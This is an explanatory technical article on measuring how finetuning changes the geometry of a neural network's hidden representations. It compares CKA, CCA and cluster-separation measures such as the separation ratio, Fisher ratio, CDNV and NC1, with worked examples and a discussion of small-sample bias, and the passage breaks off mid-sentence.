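# Measuring how finetuning changes the geometry of a neural network's hidden representations

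## Hidden representations and the two ways to measure a change in them

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) from the previous layer and computes a new one, whose entries are called activations. The vector that an inner layer computes for an input is the hidden representation of that input at that layer. Finetuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller or more specific dataset, which changes its hidden representations. The network before finetuning is called the base model.

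A test score can show that finetuning made a model better at a task, but not whether the model rearranged most of what it had learned or only adjusted its last few layers. Models with similar outputs can have quite different hidden representations, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks. Finding out what finetuning did inside the network therefore requires measuring the representations themselves.

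### From inputs to a matrix

Suppose a researcher runs *n* inputs through a network and records one layer's *p* activations for each. Stacking these activation vectors gives an *n* × *p* matrix *X*, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row is a point in *p*-dimensional space, so each layer has its own cloud of *n* points. The "geometry" of the representations means the distances and angles among those points. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) ran descriptions of colors through six models with 26 to 42 layers and a few thousand numbers in each vector.

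In an image network, a layer's activations often form a grid, which the researcher flattens into one long vector. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate vector for each, so a text of 40 tokens yields 40 vectors at every layer. The matrix has only one row per text, so the researcher has to reduce these vectors to one, a step called pooling. The usual choices are to keep the last token's vector or to average over all tokens. In models that read from left to right, only the last token's vector depends on the whole text, which is a good reason to use it. An average gives every token equal weight, so it dilutes any signal that only a few tokens carry, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains.

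The choice of pooling rule measurably affects results. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 18 distinct pooling rules on three language models using probes, which are small classifiers trained on frozen representations to test what information they hold. Each probe had to distinguish passages with a trait, such as toxicity or an academic tone, from passages without it. With last-token vectors, the probe scored a random passage with the trait above a random passage without it 76.4% of the time on average, compared with 78.0% for the best rule. For traits of medium difficulty, the gap was 4 to 11 percentage points. A before-and-after study should therefore use the same pooling rule for both models, or some of the difference it finds may come from the pooling.

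The source of the pooled tokens also matters. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) describes pooling over 128 tokens that the model itself generates. This would complicate comparing a base model with its finetuned version, since the two will usually write different continuations and their vectors would then represent different texts.

### What finetuning does to the weights

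Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer computes its output. If *W* is the weight matrix of a layer in the base model, finetuning replaces it with *W* + Δ*W*. Full finetuning can change every weight in the network. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that needs less computation because it freezes *W* and learns only Δ*W*, as the product *BA* of two thin matrices. The inner dimension these matrices share, called the rank, is small, and *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a rank of 8. At that rank, LoRA learns about 65,000 numbers for a square matrix with 4,096 rows, instead of almost 17 million.

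The effect of finetuning is hard to read directly off Δ*W*. Even the number of changed weights depends on the threshold for counting a change. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that typically 70% or more of the weights stay the same after finetuning by reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a reward signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) disputes the idea of a distinct subnetwork. With a threshold of 1% of the standard deviation of the base weights, no weights in its runs counted as changed, and the update looked like many tiny shifts. Neither count is a good measure of how the network's processing of inputs changes, because a tiny shift in an early layer passes through every later layer, while reordering neurons (along with the weights that read from them) changes many weights but leaves the network's behavior the same.

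Researchers run the same *n* inputs through the base model and the finetuned model and record each model's hidden representations in a matrix, *X* before finetuning and *Y* after. Matching rows of *X* and *Y* belong to the same input, so any difference between them comes from the weights. Finetuning normally doesn't change the architecture, so the layers are easy to pair too. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared four language models with their fully finetuned versions layer by layer. Unrelated models have no natural pairing of layers, so a researcher has to search for the best match to each one.

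### Summaries of one model and comparisons of two

Given *X* and *Y*, there are two quite different things to do.

One is to compute a number from *X* alone, compute the same number from *Y* alone, and see whether it went up or down. The separation ratio is a number of this kind. It takes the inputs that share a label as a cluster, and divides the distance between clusters by the spread within them, so that a larger value means better separated clusters. It needs labels, since without them there are no clusters to separate. (Not every one-model summary does. Klabunde and colleagues list several under "descriptive statistics", and some of them, such as the number of dimensions that the cloud of points really occupies, require nothing but the matrix.)

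The other way is to compute a single score for how similar the two matrices are, as centered kernel alignment (CKA) does. CKA needs no labels, but the rows must be matched, so the researcher must know which point after finetuning corresponds to which point before.

A toy case shows how far apart the two can come. Take four film reviews and a layer with only two neurons. In the base model the reviews sit at the corners of a square:

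| Review | Base model | Finetuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Long, favorable | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Short, favorable | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Long, unfavorable | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Short, unfavorable | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |

Finetuning has doubled the square's width and left its height unchanged. How this affects the separation ratio depends on how the eight points are labeled. If the labels are favorable and unfavorable, the clusters have moved apart while their spread has stayed the same, so the ratio rises from 2 to 4. If the labels are long and short, the distance between the clusters has stayed the same while each one has spread out, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1. CKA doesn't use labels, so it gives a single score of 0.86 for the whole change.

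### How linear CKA works

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare neural networks, adapting an older tool from the study of kernels (functions that score the similarity of two data points). It has since become one of the most widely used measures for the purpose, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). The standard version is linear CKA:

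$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here *X* and *Y* have centered columns, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula is compact but not very intuitive. It is equivalent to the following procedure:

- Center each matrix by subtracting from every column its mean. This moves the middle of the cloud to the origin.
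- For each model, form a table of pairwise similarities. The entry for inputs *i* and *j* is the dot product of their two rows, which is large when both lie far from the middle in the same direction and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The table is $XX^{\top}$ for the base model and $YY^{\top}$ for the finetuned one, and both have *n* rows and *n* columns however many neurons the layers have.
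- Correlate the two tables, entry by entry.

The procedure matches the formula because multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives exactly $\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}$. Dividing this sum by the tables' Frobenius norms gives the cosine of the angle between them. Centering makes the entries of each table add up to zero, so the cosine is also the ordinary correlation coefficient over all *n*² entries. It cannot be negative, because the numerator is a sum of squares. The score is 1 when the tables are identical up to a constant factor and 0 when no neuron in one model correlates with any neuron in the other.

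In the toy case, the similarities of the first review, the long favorable one, to all four reviews (itself included) are 2, 0, 0, −2 in the base model and 5, 3, −3, −5 in the finetuned one. Finetuning made this review more similar to the short favorable one than to the long unfavorable one, whereas it was equally similar to both in the base model. Multiplying the matching entries of the two full similarity tables and adding the products gives 80. Dividing that by the product of the tables' sizes, √32 and √272, gives 0.86.

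A researcher can replace the dot product with another similarity, such as one that decays with distance, as Loyola and colleagues do. Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their experiments.

Certain changes to the representations, called invariances, leave CKA the same. Rotating or reflecting the whole cloud of points has no effect, because dot products do not depend on the direction of the axes. Renumbering the neurons is a special case of this, and a useful measure should not depend on it because the numbering is arbitrary. Multiplying all the activations by the same positive constant has no effect because the constant cancels in the division, and adding the same vector to every point has no effect because centering removes it.

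*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that, because of these invariances, CKA would stay near 1 if finetuning merely rotated the space, however far each input's vector turned from its old direction. CKA would be exactly 1 if finetuning added the same vector to every input's representation (a mean shift). These operations would not change the separation ratio either, so they cannot be why the two measures give different results.

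### Why not ignore every linear map?

Some researchers wanted a broader invariance, to all invertible linear maps. Such a map can rotate the cloud and stretch or squeeze it by different amounts in different directions, but it can't flatten it completely in any direction. The argument for ignoring these maps is that the next layer can undo them. If *X* becomes *XA*, the next layer's weights can change from *W* to *A*⁻¹*W*, and the output stays the same.

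The classical measure with this property is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds the weighted sum of the columns of *X* and the weighted sum of the columns of *Y* that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.

Kornblith and colleagues reject invariance to all invertible linear maps. One reason is that when a layer has at least as many neurons as the study has inputs, a measure with this invariance must give every full-rank representation the same score. This follows because, for any two sets of *n* linearly independent rows, some invertible linear map carries one set to the other. A study that ran a thousand texts through a finetuned language model whose vectors have a few thousand numbers each would have this problem.

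They also argue that scale carries information. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a representation affects what the network learns, even if the next layer could in principle undo the stretch. Networks trained from different random starting weights also end up with similar directions of greatest variation. CKA accounts for this by weighting each direction by its variance, whereas CCA gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the one with the most.

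Their experiment supports the choice of linear CKA, but not conclusively. They trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starts, then used each measure to find which layer in another network was most similar to a given layer. The correct match is the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time, while two versions of CCA found it 1.4% and 10.6% of the time. On Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the measures differed much less. All of them did reasonably well, and one version of CCA was among the slightly better ones. Matching layers across independently trained networks is also a different task from detecting what finetuning did to a single network, where we already know which layers correspond.

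In the toy case, the stretch from square to rectangle is an invertible linear map, so CCA gives a perfect score of 1, indicating no change, even though the separation ratio has doubled or halved. A linear probe would not detect the stretch either, since it could sort the four reviews correctly by tone or by length both before and after. Procrustes distance, another common measure, does detect it. This is the distance that remains after rotating one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible. Unlike CKA, it is sensitive to overall scale and to mean shifts unless the researcher removes them first.

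The remaining two measures, the separation ratio and CKA, both respond to the stretch, but in different ways. If the ratio rises from 2 to 4, the chosen groups have become easier to tell apart, but the points inside each group may or may not have kept their places. A CKA of 0.86 means that the arrangement as a whole has changed, but a researcher can't determine from it which groups moved, or whether they moved together or apart.

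## How cluster separation is computed

The separation ratio is one of several measures that compare the distance between clusters with the spread within each one. Some rise as clusters separate and others fall, and the same name can refer to formulas that give quite different numbers. Four points in a plane are enough to show how most of these measures work. Let cluster A consist of (0, 0) and (0, 2), and cluster B of (4, 0) and (4, 2).

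### Measures built on centroids

The centroid $\mu_c$ of cluster *c* is the mean of its members. The total variance $v_c$ is the mean squared distance of the members from that centroid, which equals the sum of the neurons' variances within the cluster. Here the centroids are (0, 1) and (4, 1). Every point is at distance 1 from its centroid, so both total variances are 1.

The separation ratio divides the mean distance between centroids by the root mean square distance of members from their own centroid:

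$$R=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{i<j}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_c\,v_c}}$$

In the example this is 4/1 = 4.

The Fisher ratio does much the same with squared distances. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, set out the covariance matrices it needs, for clusters of equal size. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ describes how members scatter around their own centroid, and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ describes how the centroids scatter around the overall mean. The two add up to the total covariance, $\Sigma_T=\Sigma_B+\Sigma_W$, so all the variance in a layer lies either between clusters or within them. The trace of a covariance matrix (the sum of its diagonal) is a total variance, and the Fisher ratio is

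$$F=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W}$$

In the example, each centroid is 2 units from the overall mean, so the numerator is 2² = 4. The denominator is 1, so the ratio is 4. As with the separation ratio, a larger value means the clusters are better separated.

Other versions of the Fisher ratio give different values. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) divides the squared distance between two centroids by the sum of the two variances, each apparently averaged over the dimensions. On the same four points, this gives 16, or 8 if each variance is summed over the dimensions instead. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, summing instead of averaging changes the result by a factor of 4,096, so comparing Fisher ratios across papers makes little sense without checking the formulas.

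Class-distance normalized variance (CDNV) puts the spread on top. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, define it for a pair of clusters as

$$V_{ij}=\frac{v_i+v_j}{2\,\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2}$$

and average it over all pairs. The example gives 2/32 = 0.0625, and here a smaller value means better separated clusters. Some later work leaves out the 2 in the denominator, which doubles every value.

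With two clusters of equal size, each of these three measures determines the other two: CDNV is $1/R^2$ and the Fisher ratio is $R^2/4$. (*R* and *F* are both 4 in the example by coincidence.) With three or more clusters, these relations can fail because the measures average over pairs of clusters in different ways.

### Spread that doesn't matter for telling clusters apart

All three measures count spread in every direction equally. NC1 does not. It comes from research on neural collapse, the tendency, late in classifier training, for each class to shrink toward its centroid while the centroids become evenly spaced. NC1 measures the shrinking. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, compute it for *K* classes as

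$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Sigma_B$. This inverts the matrix in the directions where the centroids differ and leaves zeros everywhere else. A smaller value means better separated clusters.

In the example, all the spread within clusters is vertical and the whole gap between centroids is horizontal:

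$$\Sigma_W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_B^{\dagger}=\begin{pmatrix}1/4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Their product is zero, so NC1 is 0, the value for perfect collapse, even though neither cluster has collapsed. Rotating each cluster by 90 degrees around its own centroid moves A to (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and B to (3, 1) and (5, 1). The separation ratio, the Fisher ratio and CDNV don't change, but NC1 rises to 0.125 because the spread now lies along the line between the centroids.

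This matters more in a real layer than in the plane. The centroids of *K* classes span at most *K* − 1 directions around their mean, so with 10 classes and 4,096 neurons, NC1 doesn't measure the spread in at least 4,087 directions. Li, Liu and colleagues mention CDNV as an alternative to NC1 because the pseudo-inverse takes a lot of computation for large models, but the two measures can give different answers. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), which includes finetuning experiments, builds a "normalized within-class variance" from the same two covariance matrices, and a low value again indicates collapse.

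Whether to ignore sideways spread depends on the question. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, argue for ignoring it when the question is how well a simple classifier could use the representations. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest centroid decides between two clusters by the input's position along the line joining their centroids. Spread at right angles to that line can't change the decision. They therefore use a directional CDNV,

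$$\tilde V_{ij}=\frac{u_{ij}^{\top}\Sigma_i\,u_{ij}}{\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2}$$

where $u_{ij}$ is the unit vector pointing from one centroid to the other and $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance within cluster *i*. It is 0 for the original four points and 0.0625 once the clusters are turned. In image models trained without labels, they found that the directional value fell sharply during training even where ordinary CDNV stayed large.

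In high dimensions, two clusters can have a low separation ratio and still barely overlap. Suppose that two clusters in a 4,096-dimensional layer each have a variance of 1 in every direction and that their centroids are 10 apart. The within-cluster spread is √4,096 = 64, so the separation ratio is only 10/64 ≈ 0.16. But along the line between the centroids, the standard deviation is 1 and the midpoint is 5 away from each centroid. If the spread is normally distributed, a nearest-centroid classifier that knows the true centroids gets fewer than one input in a million wrong. A low separation ratio is therefore poor evidence that a model has mixed up two classes. It may only mean that most of the variation within each class is unrelated to the difference between them, which is true of most classes. Photographs of dogs, for example, differ in many ways that don't help distinguish dogs from cats.

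### Measures built on individual points

The pairwise ratio measures cluster separation without using centroids. It is the mean distance between two inputs from different clusters divided by the mean distance between two inputs from the same cluster, so a larger ratio means the clusters are better separated. In the example, two of the four distances between clusters are 4 and the other two are √20, for a mean of 4.24. The two points in each cluster are 2 apart, so the ratio is 2.12.

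The pairwise ratio is about 1, not 0, when there is no separation, because the spread of the clusters also contributes to the numerator. The mean squared distance between members of different clusters is the squared distance between the centroids plus the total variances of both clusters. When the spread is much larger than the distance between the centroids, the ratio stays close to 1. It is about 1.006 for the two clusters that are 10 apart in 4,096 dimensions.

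The silhouette score compares distances one input at a time. For input *i*, let $a_i$ be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b_i$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

and the score is the average over all inputs. It runs from −1 to 1, and larger means better separated. A negative value for an input means that it lies closer, on average, to another cluster than to its own. In the example every point has *a* = 2 and *b* = 4.24, so the score is 2.24/4.24 = 0.53. Because the score can't exceed 1, it flattens out as clusters separate, and a change between two already well separated arrangements will look small.

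*DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) instead measures the empty space between clusters, without dividing by the spread. Its algorithm allows a label to have more than one cluster. It starts with every input as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest two clusters that share a label. It rejects a merger if the convex hull of the result (the smallest convex shape that contains all its points) would overlap a cluster with a different label. If it ends with one cluster per label, flat boundaries are enough to separate the labels. On a task with 17 parts of speech, the algorithm found 17 clusters in the representations of four of the five language models tested, and 1,487 in those of RoBERTa-large.

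To find the distance between two of these clusters, they train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. The distance from the boundary to those points is the margin, and twice the margin is the distance between the two clusters' convex hulls. They report the smallest such distance over all pairs of clusters with different labels, and compare this value for a text model before and after finetuning. A larger value means the clusters are better separated.

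Only the outermost points determine the margin. Adding inputs can shrink it but never widen it, so both models need to be measured on the same inputs. The number of clusters is uninformative in small studies. If there are no more inputs than dimensions, and the points are in general position, the hulls of differently labeled groups never overlap, whatever the labels are. A study with 1,000 texts and a 4,096-dimensional layer would find one cluster per label even if the labels were random.

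### The same ratio from opposite changes

Suppose finetuning doubles the gap in the four-point example by moving cluster B to (8, 0) and (8, 2). The separation ratio rises from 4 to 8/1 = 8. If finetuning instead leaves the centroids in place and moves every point halfway toward its own centroid, the ratio also rises to 4/0.5 = 8.

| Measure | Better separated | Original points | Clusters turned | Gap doubled | Spread halved |
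|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation ratio | larger | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Pairwise ratio | larger | 2.12 | 2 | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| Fisher ratio | larger | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| CDNV | smaller | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| NC1 | smaller | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Silhouette score | larger | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Distance between centroids | | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Within-cluster spread | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

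The last two columns match on every measure of separation because doubling the gap gives the same arrangement as halving the spread, but twice as large and shifted. Any measure that ignores overall scale and position gives the same value for both, and the CKA between them is exactly 1. Only the raw distances in the last two rows show whether a model has pushed two classes apart or made the members of each class more alike.

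This has happened with trained networks, although in a study of anomaly detection, not finetuning. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through an inner representation. They trained each network on images of a few handwritten digits, added an inner stage meant to make the representation more compact, and compared the clusters of digits at that stage's input and output. Their ratio divides the mean distance between centroids by the mean distance of members from their centroid, whereas the separation ratio here uses the root mean square.

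In an experiment by Yamaç and colleagues with the digits 4, 5 and 7 and one version of their training objective, the ratio rose by 7.6% even though the distance between centroids fell by 3.1%. The ratio rose because the clusters shrank faster, by 10.0%. In all 16 configurations that used the new objective, the ratio rose and the centroids moved closer together. A reader who saw only the ratio would probably have concluded that the clusters had moved apart. Yamaç and colleagues point out that the ratio does not isolate separation from compactness, and they report its numerator and denominator separately.

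Raw distances also have a weakness, because they depend on the scale of the activations. If finetuning doubles every activation, the distance between centroids and the spread both double, even though the clusters are arranged the same way. Reporting both makes this easy to spot, since they rise by the same factor. The distance that DirectProbe reports would also double, but without a spread to compare it with, readers couldn't tell that only the scale had changed.

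### Choices that move the number

The formulas leave several decisions to the researcher, and some of them matter as much as the choice of measure.

**Euclidean or cosine distance.** Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. If finetuning mostly changes the vectors' lengths, Euclidean distances will change more than cosine distances. Scaling all vectors to unit length first, as Sahoo and colleagues do, has a similar effect to using cosine distance, because the squared Euclidean distance between two unit vectors is twice their cosine distance.

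**Centering.** Centering moves every point by the same amount, so it leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. It can greatly change cosine distances, because the angle between two vectors depends on where the origin is. In the four-point example, the cosine distance between the centroids (0, 1) and (4, 1) is 0.76. Adding 100 to every first coordinate reduces it to less than one ten-millionth. Centering the points on their overall mean raises it to 2, the maximum, because the centroids then lie in opposite directions from the origin.

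With two clusters of equal size, centering puts the centroids in exactly opposite directions from the origin unless they coincide. The cosine distance between them is then 2 however close together they are, so it doesn't measure separation. With more clusters, the cosine distance between centered centroids is informative. Papyan and colleagues use the angles between centered centroids to test whether the centroids are evenly spaced, in which case each cosine is −1/(*K* − 1) for *K* clusters. But a finetuning study that uses cosine distance without centering may report a change in separation when only the mean has shifted.

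A few high-variance directions can dominate the within-cluster spread. Suppose one neuron in a layer of 4,096 has a standard deviation of 100 within each cluster and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. That neuron's variance is 10,000, more than the other 4,095 combined. It raises the within-cluster spread from 64 to 119 and, if its activity is unrelated to the labels, cuts the separation ratio almost in half. Finetuning that only reduced this neuron's standard deviation to 1 would nearly double the ratio without moving any centroid.

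One remedy is to standardize each neuron by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. However, dividing each model's activations by that model's own standard deviations can erase the change under study. In the four-point example, the original points, the version with the doubled gap and the version with the halved spread all become the same square, with a separation ratio of 2. Yamaç and colleagues avoid this by computing the means and standard deviations once, at the input of their added stage, and applying them to both representations. A finetuning study can do the same by using the base model's means and standard deviations for both models. A drawback of standardizing is that the result depends on the axes, so rotating the points beforehand would change it.

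The separation ratio and the Fisher ratio can rise sharply even when the two closest clusters get no farther apart. For example, three clusters might each have a total variance of 1, with centroids on a line at 0, 1 and 10. Moving the farthest centroid from 10 to 20 doubles the separation ratio, from 6.7 to 13.3, and raises the Fisher ratio from 20 to 85. CDNV barely changes, from 0.341 to 0.335, because it averages inverse squared distances and is therefore dominated by close pairs. The smallest distance between centroids stays at 1.

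Close pairs of classes matter most for predicting which ones a model might confuse. Zhou and Srikumar divided the pairs of labels in each of five tasks into small, medium and large distances, and at least 93% of the best classifier's errors were between labels a small distance apart. But the smallest distance depends on a single pair, which may be unusual. A list of all the pairwise distances before and after finetuning (136 pairs for 17 labels) is more useful than either summary.

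### Separation that comes from small samples

A centroid computed from a limited number of inputs is an estimate, and errors in the estimates make clusters look farther apart than they are. The estimated centroid of cluster A is $\hat\mu_A=\mu_A+\varepsilon_A$, where $\mu_A$ is the centroid that unlimited data would give and $\varepsilon_A$ is the error. The error averages to zero over repeated samples, but for $n_A$ independently drawn inputs its expected squared length is $v_A/n_A$, just as the variance of any mean is the variance of one observation divided by the sample size. The same is true for cluster B.

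The difference between the estimated centroids is the true difference plus $\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B$. When we square its length and take the expectation, the cross terms vanish, because the errors average to zero and are independent of each other. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\mu_A-\hat\mu_B\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2+\frac{v_A}{n_A}+\frac{v_B}{n_B}$$

So the expected squared distance exceeds the true one by the sum of the two clusters' total variances, each divided by the cluster's size. Suppose two clusters in a layer with 4,096 dimensions don't differ, and each has 50 inputs and a variance of 1 in every dimension. The total variance of each cluster is 4,096, so the expected squared distance is 2 × 4,096/50 ≈ 164, and the centroids appear to be about 12.8 apart. Dividing by the spread of 64 gives a separation ratio of about 0.2, which is higher than the true ratio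 of 0.16 for the clusters that a classifier could separate almost without error.

With two clusters of *n* inputs each and equal variances, this false separation is roughly √(2/*n*), whatever the number of dimensions. It is 0.45 with 10 inputs per cluster and 0.1 with 200. It varies less between samples when there are more dimensions, because the chance deviations average out. With 50 inputs per cluster and 4,096 independent dimensions, nearly every sample would give a ratio between 0.195 and 0.205, though the range would be wider for real neurons, whose activations are correlated. Getting the same ratio again with fresh inputs is therefore no evidence that the separation is real, but a control run with shuffled labels would reveal a false separation.

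The bias does not cancel in a before-and-after comparison, even though both models see the same inputs. It adds about 2/*n* to the square of the ratio, which hides real changes when the separation is small. If finetuning doubles the true ratio from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio measured with 50 inputs per cluster will rise from about 0.22 to 0.28, or 26%. Raw distances are also biased. If two clusters have the same true centroid and finetuning doubles their spread, the measured distance between their centroids doubles as well.

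CDNV has the same problem, but the overestimated distance is in its denominator, so the value is too small and the clusters again look better separated than they are. Galanti and colleagues prove an upper limit on the CDNV of unseen inputs, given the value on a training sample. The allowance they add typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs per class. Their limit also has to account for a separate effect, since a network may fit its training inputs more tightly than new ones. The average distances in the pairwise ratio have no small-sample bias if the researcher leaves out each input's distance to itself, but this helps little because the ratio is so insensitive in high dimensions.

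Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier when comparing patterns of brain activity. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) explains that noise makes estimated distances positive even when the true distance is zero, which complicates comparisons, especially of ratios, between brain regions or people with different levels of noise. The same difficulty arises when comparing a base model with a finetuned model whose clusters differ in spread.

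That paper's solution is to split the data. To apply this to clusters of hidden representations, the researcher divides each cluster's inputs into two halves, computes the difference between the cluster centroids in each half, and takes the dot product of the two differences. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the dot product doesn't square them, and its expected value is correct. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) derives the bias and this correction in the same way.

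One can also correct the bias directly by estimating $v_A/n_A$ and $v_B/n_B$ from the data and subtracting them from the squared distance. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026) compares corrections based on the variance within classes with corrections based on splitting the data. For Euclidean distance, it recommends replacing the current form of cross-validation with either a generalized version or a within-class correction. The within-class correction was usually the more accurate of the two in its simulations. An unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative when the true distance is close to zero. Setting negative estimates to zero would bring back part of the bias, so it is better to average the squared distances without changing them and take any square root only afterward.

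## What exact calculation shows about separation ratios and CKA

A model simple enough to solve exactly helps show how far the separation ratio and CKA can disagree. Unless a source is named, the figures below are original calculations from the definitions, not published results.

### Two clusters in 100 dimensions

Take a layer with 100 neurons and two clusters of equal size. The centroids lie at +*a* and −*a* on the first axis, and each neuron has noise with a variance of 1, independent of the other neurons and of the label. An input's representation in the base model is

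$$x=a\,s\,e_1+z$$

where *s* is +1 or −1 depending on the cluster, $e_1$ is the unit vector along the first axis and *z* is the noise. Finetuning moves the centroids to ±*b* but doesn't change any input's noise, so $y=b\,s\,e_1+z$. Every point keeps its place relative to its centroid, and only the gap changes.

The centroids are 2*a* apart and the within-cluster spread is √100 = 10, so the separation ratio is *a*/5.

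For CKA, Kornblith and colleagues note that the numerator is, up to a constant, the squared Frobenius norm of the cross-covariance matrix. With unlimited data, the formula therefore becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert\Sigma_{XY}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Sigma_{X}\rVert_F\,\lVert\Sigma_{Y}\rVert_F}$$

All three matrices are diagonal here because the noise is independent across neurons. The first entry of $\Sigma_{XY}$ is the mean of $(as+z_1)(bs+z_1)$. Since $s^2=1$ and the noise is unrelated to *s*, this is *ab* + 1. The other 99 diagonal entries are 1. In the same way, $\Sigma_X$ starts with *a*² + 1 and $\Sigma_Y$ with *b*² + 1. Squaring the entries and adding them up gives

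$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{(ab+1)^2+99}{\sqrt{\left[(a^2+1)^2+99\right]\left[(b^2+1)^2+99\right]}}$$

### A large change in the ratio with CKA near 1

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the separation ratio triples from 0.2 to 0.6. CKA is 115/√(103 × 199) = 0.80.

Suppose the layer has one more direction, with a variance of 100, that is unrelated to the labels and unchanged by finetuning. The within-cluster spread rises from 10 to √200 ≈ 14.1 in both models. This lowers the separation ratio by the same factor before and after finetuning, so finetuning still triples the ratio. But the extra direction adds 100² = 10,000 to every sum in the CKA formula, which raises the score to 10,115/√(10,103 × 10,199) = 0.996.

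The error rate of a classifier that splits the inputs at zero on the first axis falls from 15.9% to 0.13%, even though the layer's CKA is 0.996, a value few researchers would investigate. If the extra direction has a variance of 1,000 instead of 100, the error rate falls by the same amount but CKA is 0.99996, so no CKA cutoff below 1 can rule out a large change in separation.

The reason is that CKA weights directions by their variance. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator multiplies the overlap between a direction in one model and a direction in the other by both variances, so a direction that finetuning leaves unchanged counts by the square of its variance. In the example, the extra direction carries half of the base model's variance but contributes 99% of the sum of squares in that model's norm. The direction that separates the clusters contributes about 0.04% (4 parts in 10,103).

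The table shows how both versions of the layer respond as *b* grows from 1. The separation ratios are for the original 100 dimensions.

| *b* | Separation ratio | CKA | CKA with the extra direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.956 | 0.9995 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.803 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.478 | 0.971 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.214 | 0.714 |
| no limit | no limit | 0.0985 | 0.010 |

The extra direction hides only moderate changes. Once the gap is large enough to dominate the finetuned model, the score falls lower than it would have without the extra direction.

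Small changes barely lower CKA in either version. *POUR* (2025), which proposes a method for making networks forget selected training data, proves that stretching the axes by slightly different amounts lowers CKA by at most a multiple of the size of the stretch. The actual drop is smaller than this bound suggests. CKA is flat near its maximum of 1, so the drop grows with the square of the stretch. Raising *a* from 1 to 1.1 increases the separation ratio by 10% but lowers CKA by only 0.0003.

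Averaging also helps explain the insensitivity. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) cites a result that linear CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree on average over a distribution of decoding tasks. A researcher's labels define only one such task, so finetuning can greatly change the agreement on that task and leave the average almost unchanged.

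### A low CKA with a classifier that still works

CKA can also be low when much of what a user of the network cares about is intact. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove what happens when one group of points moves away from the rest. Let *S* be the points that stay where they are and ρ their share of all the points. The others all move a distance *c* in the same direction. As *c* grows without limit, the CKA between the original and the changed representation tends to

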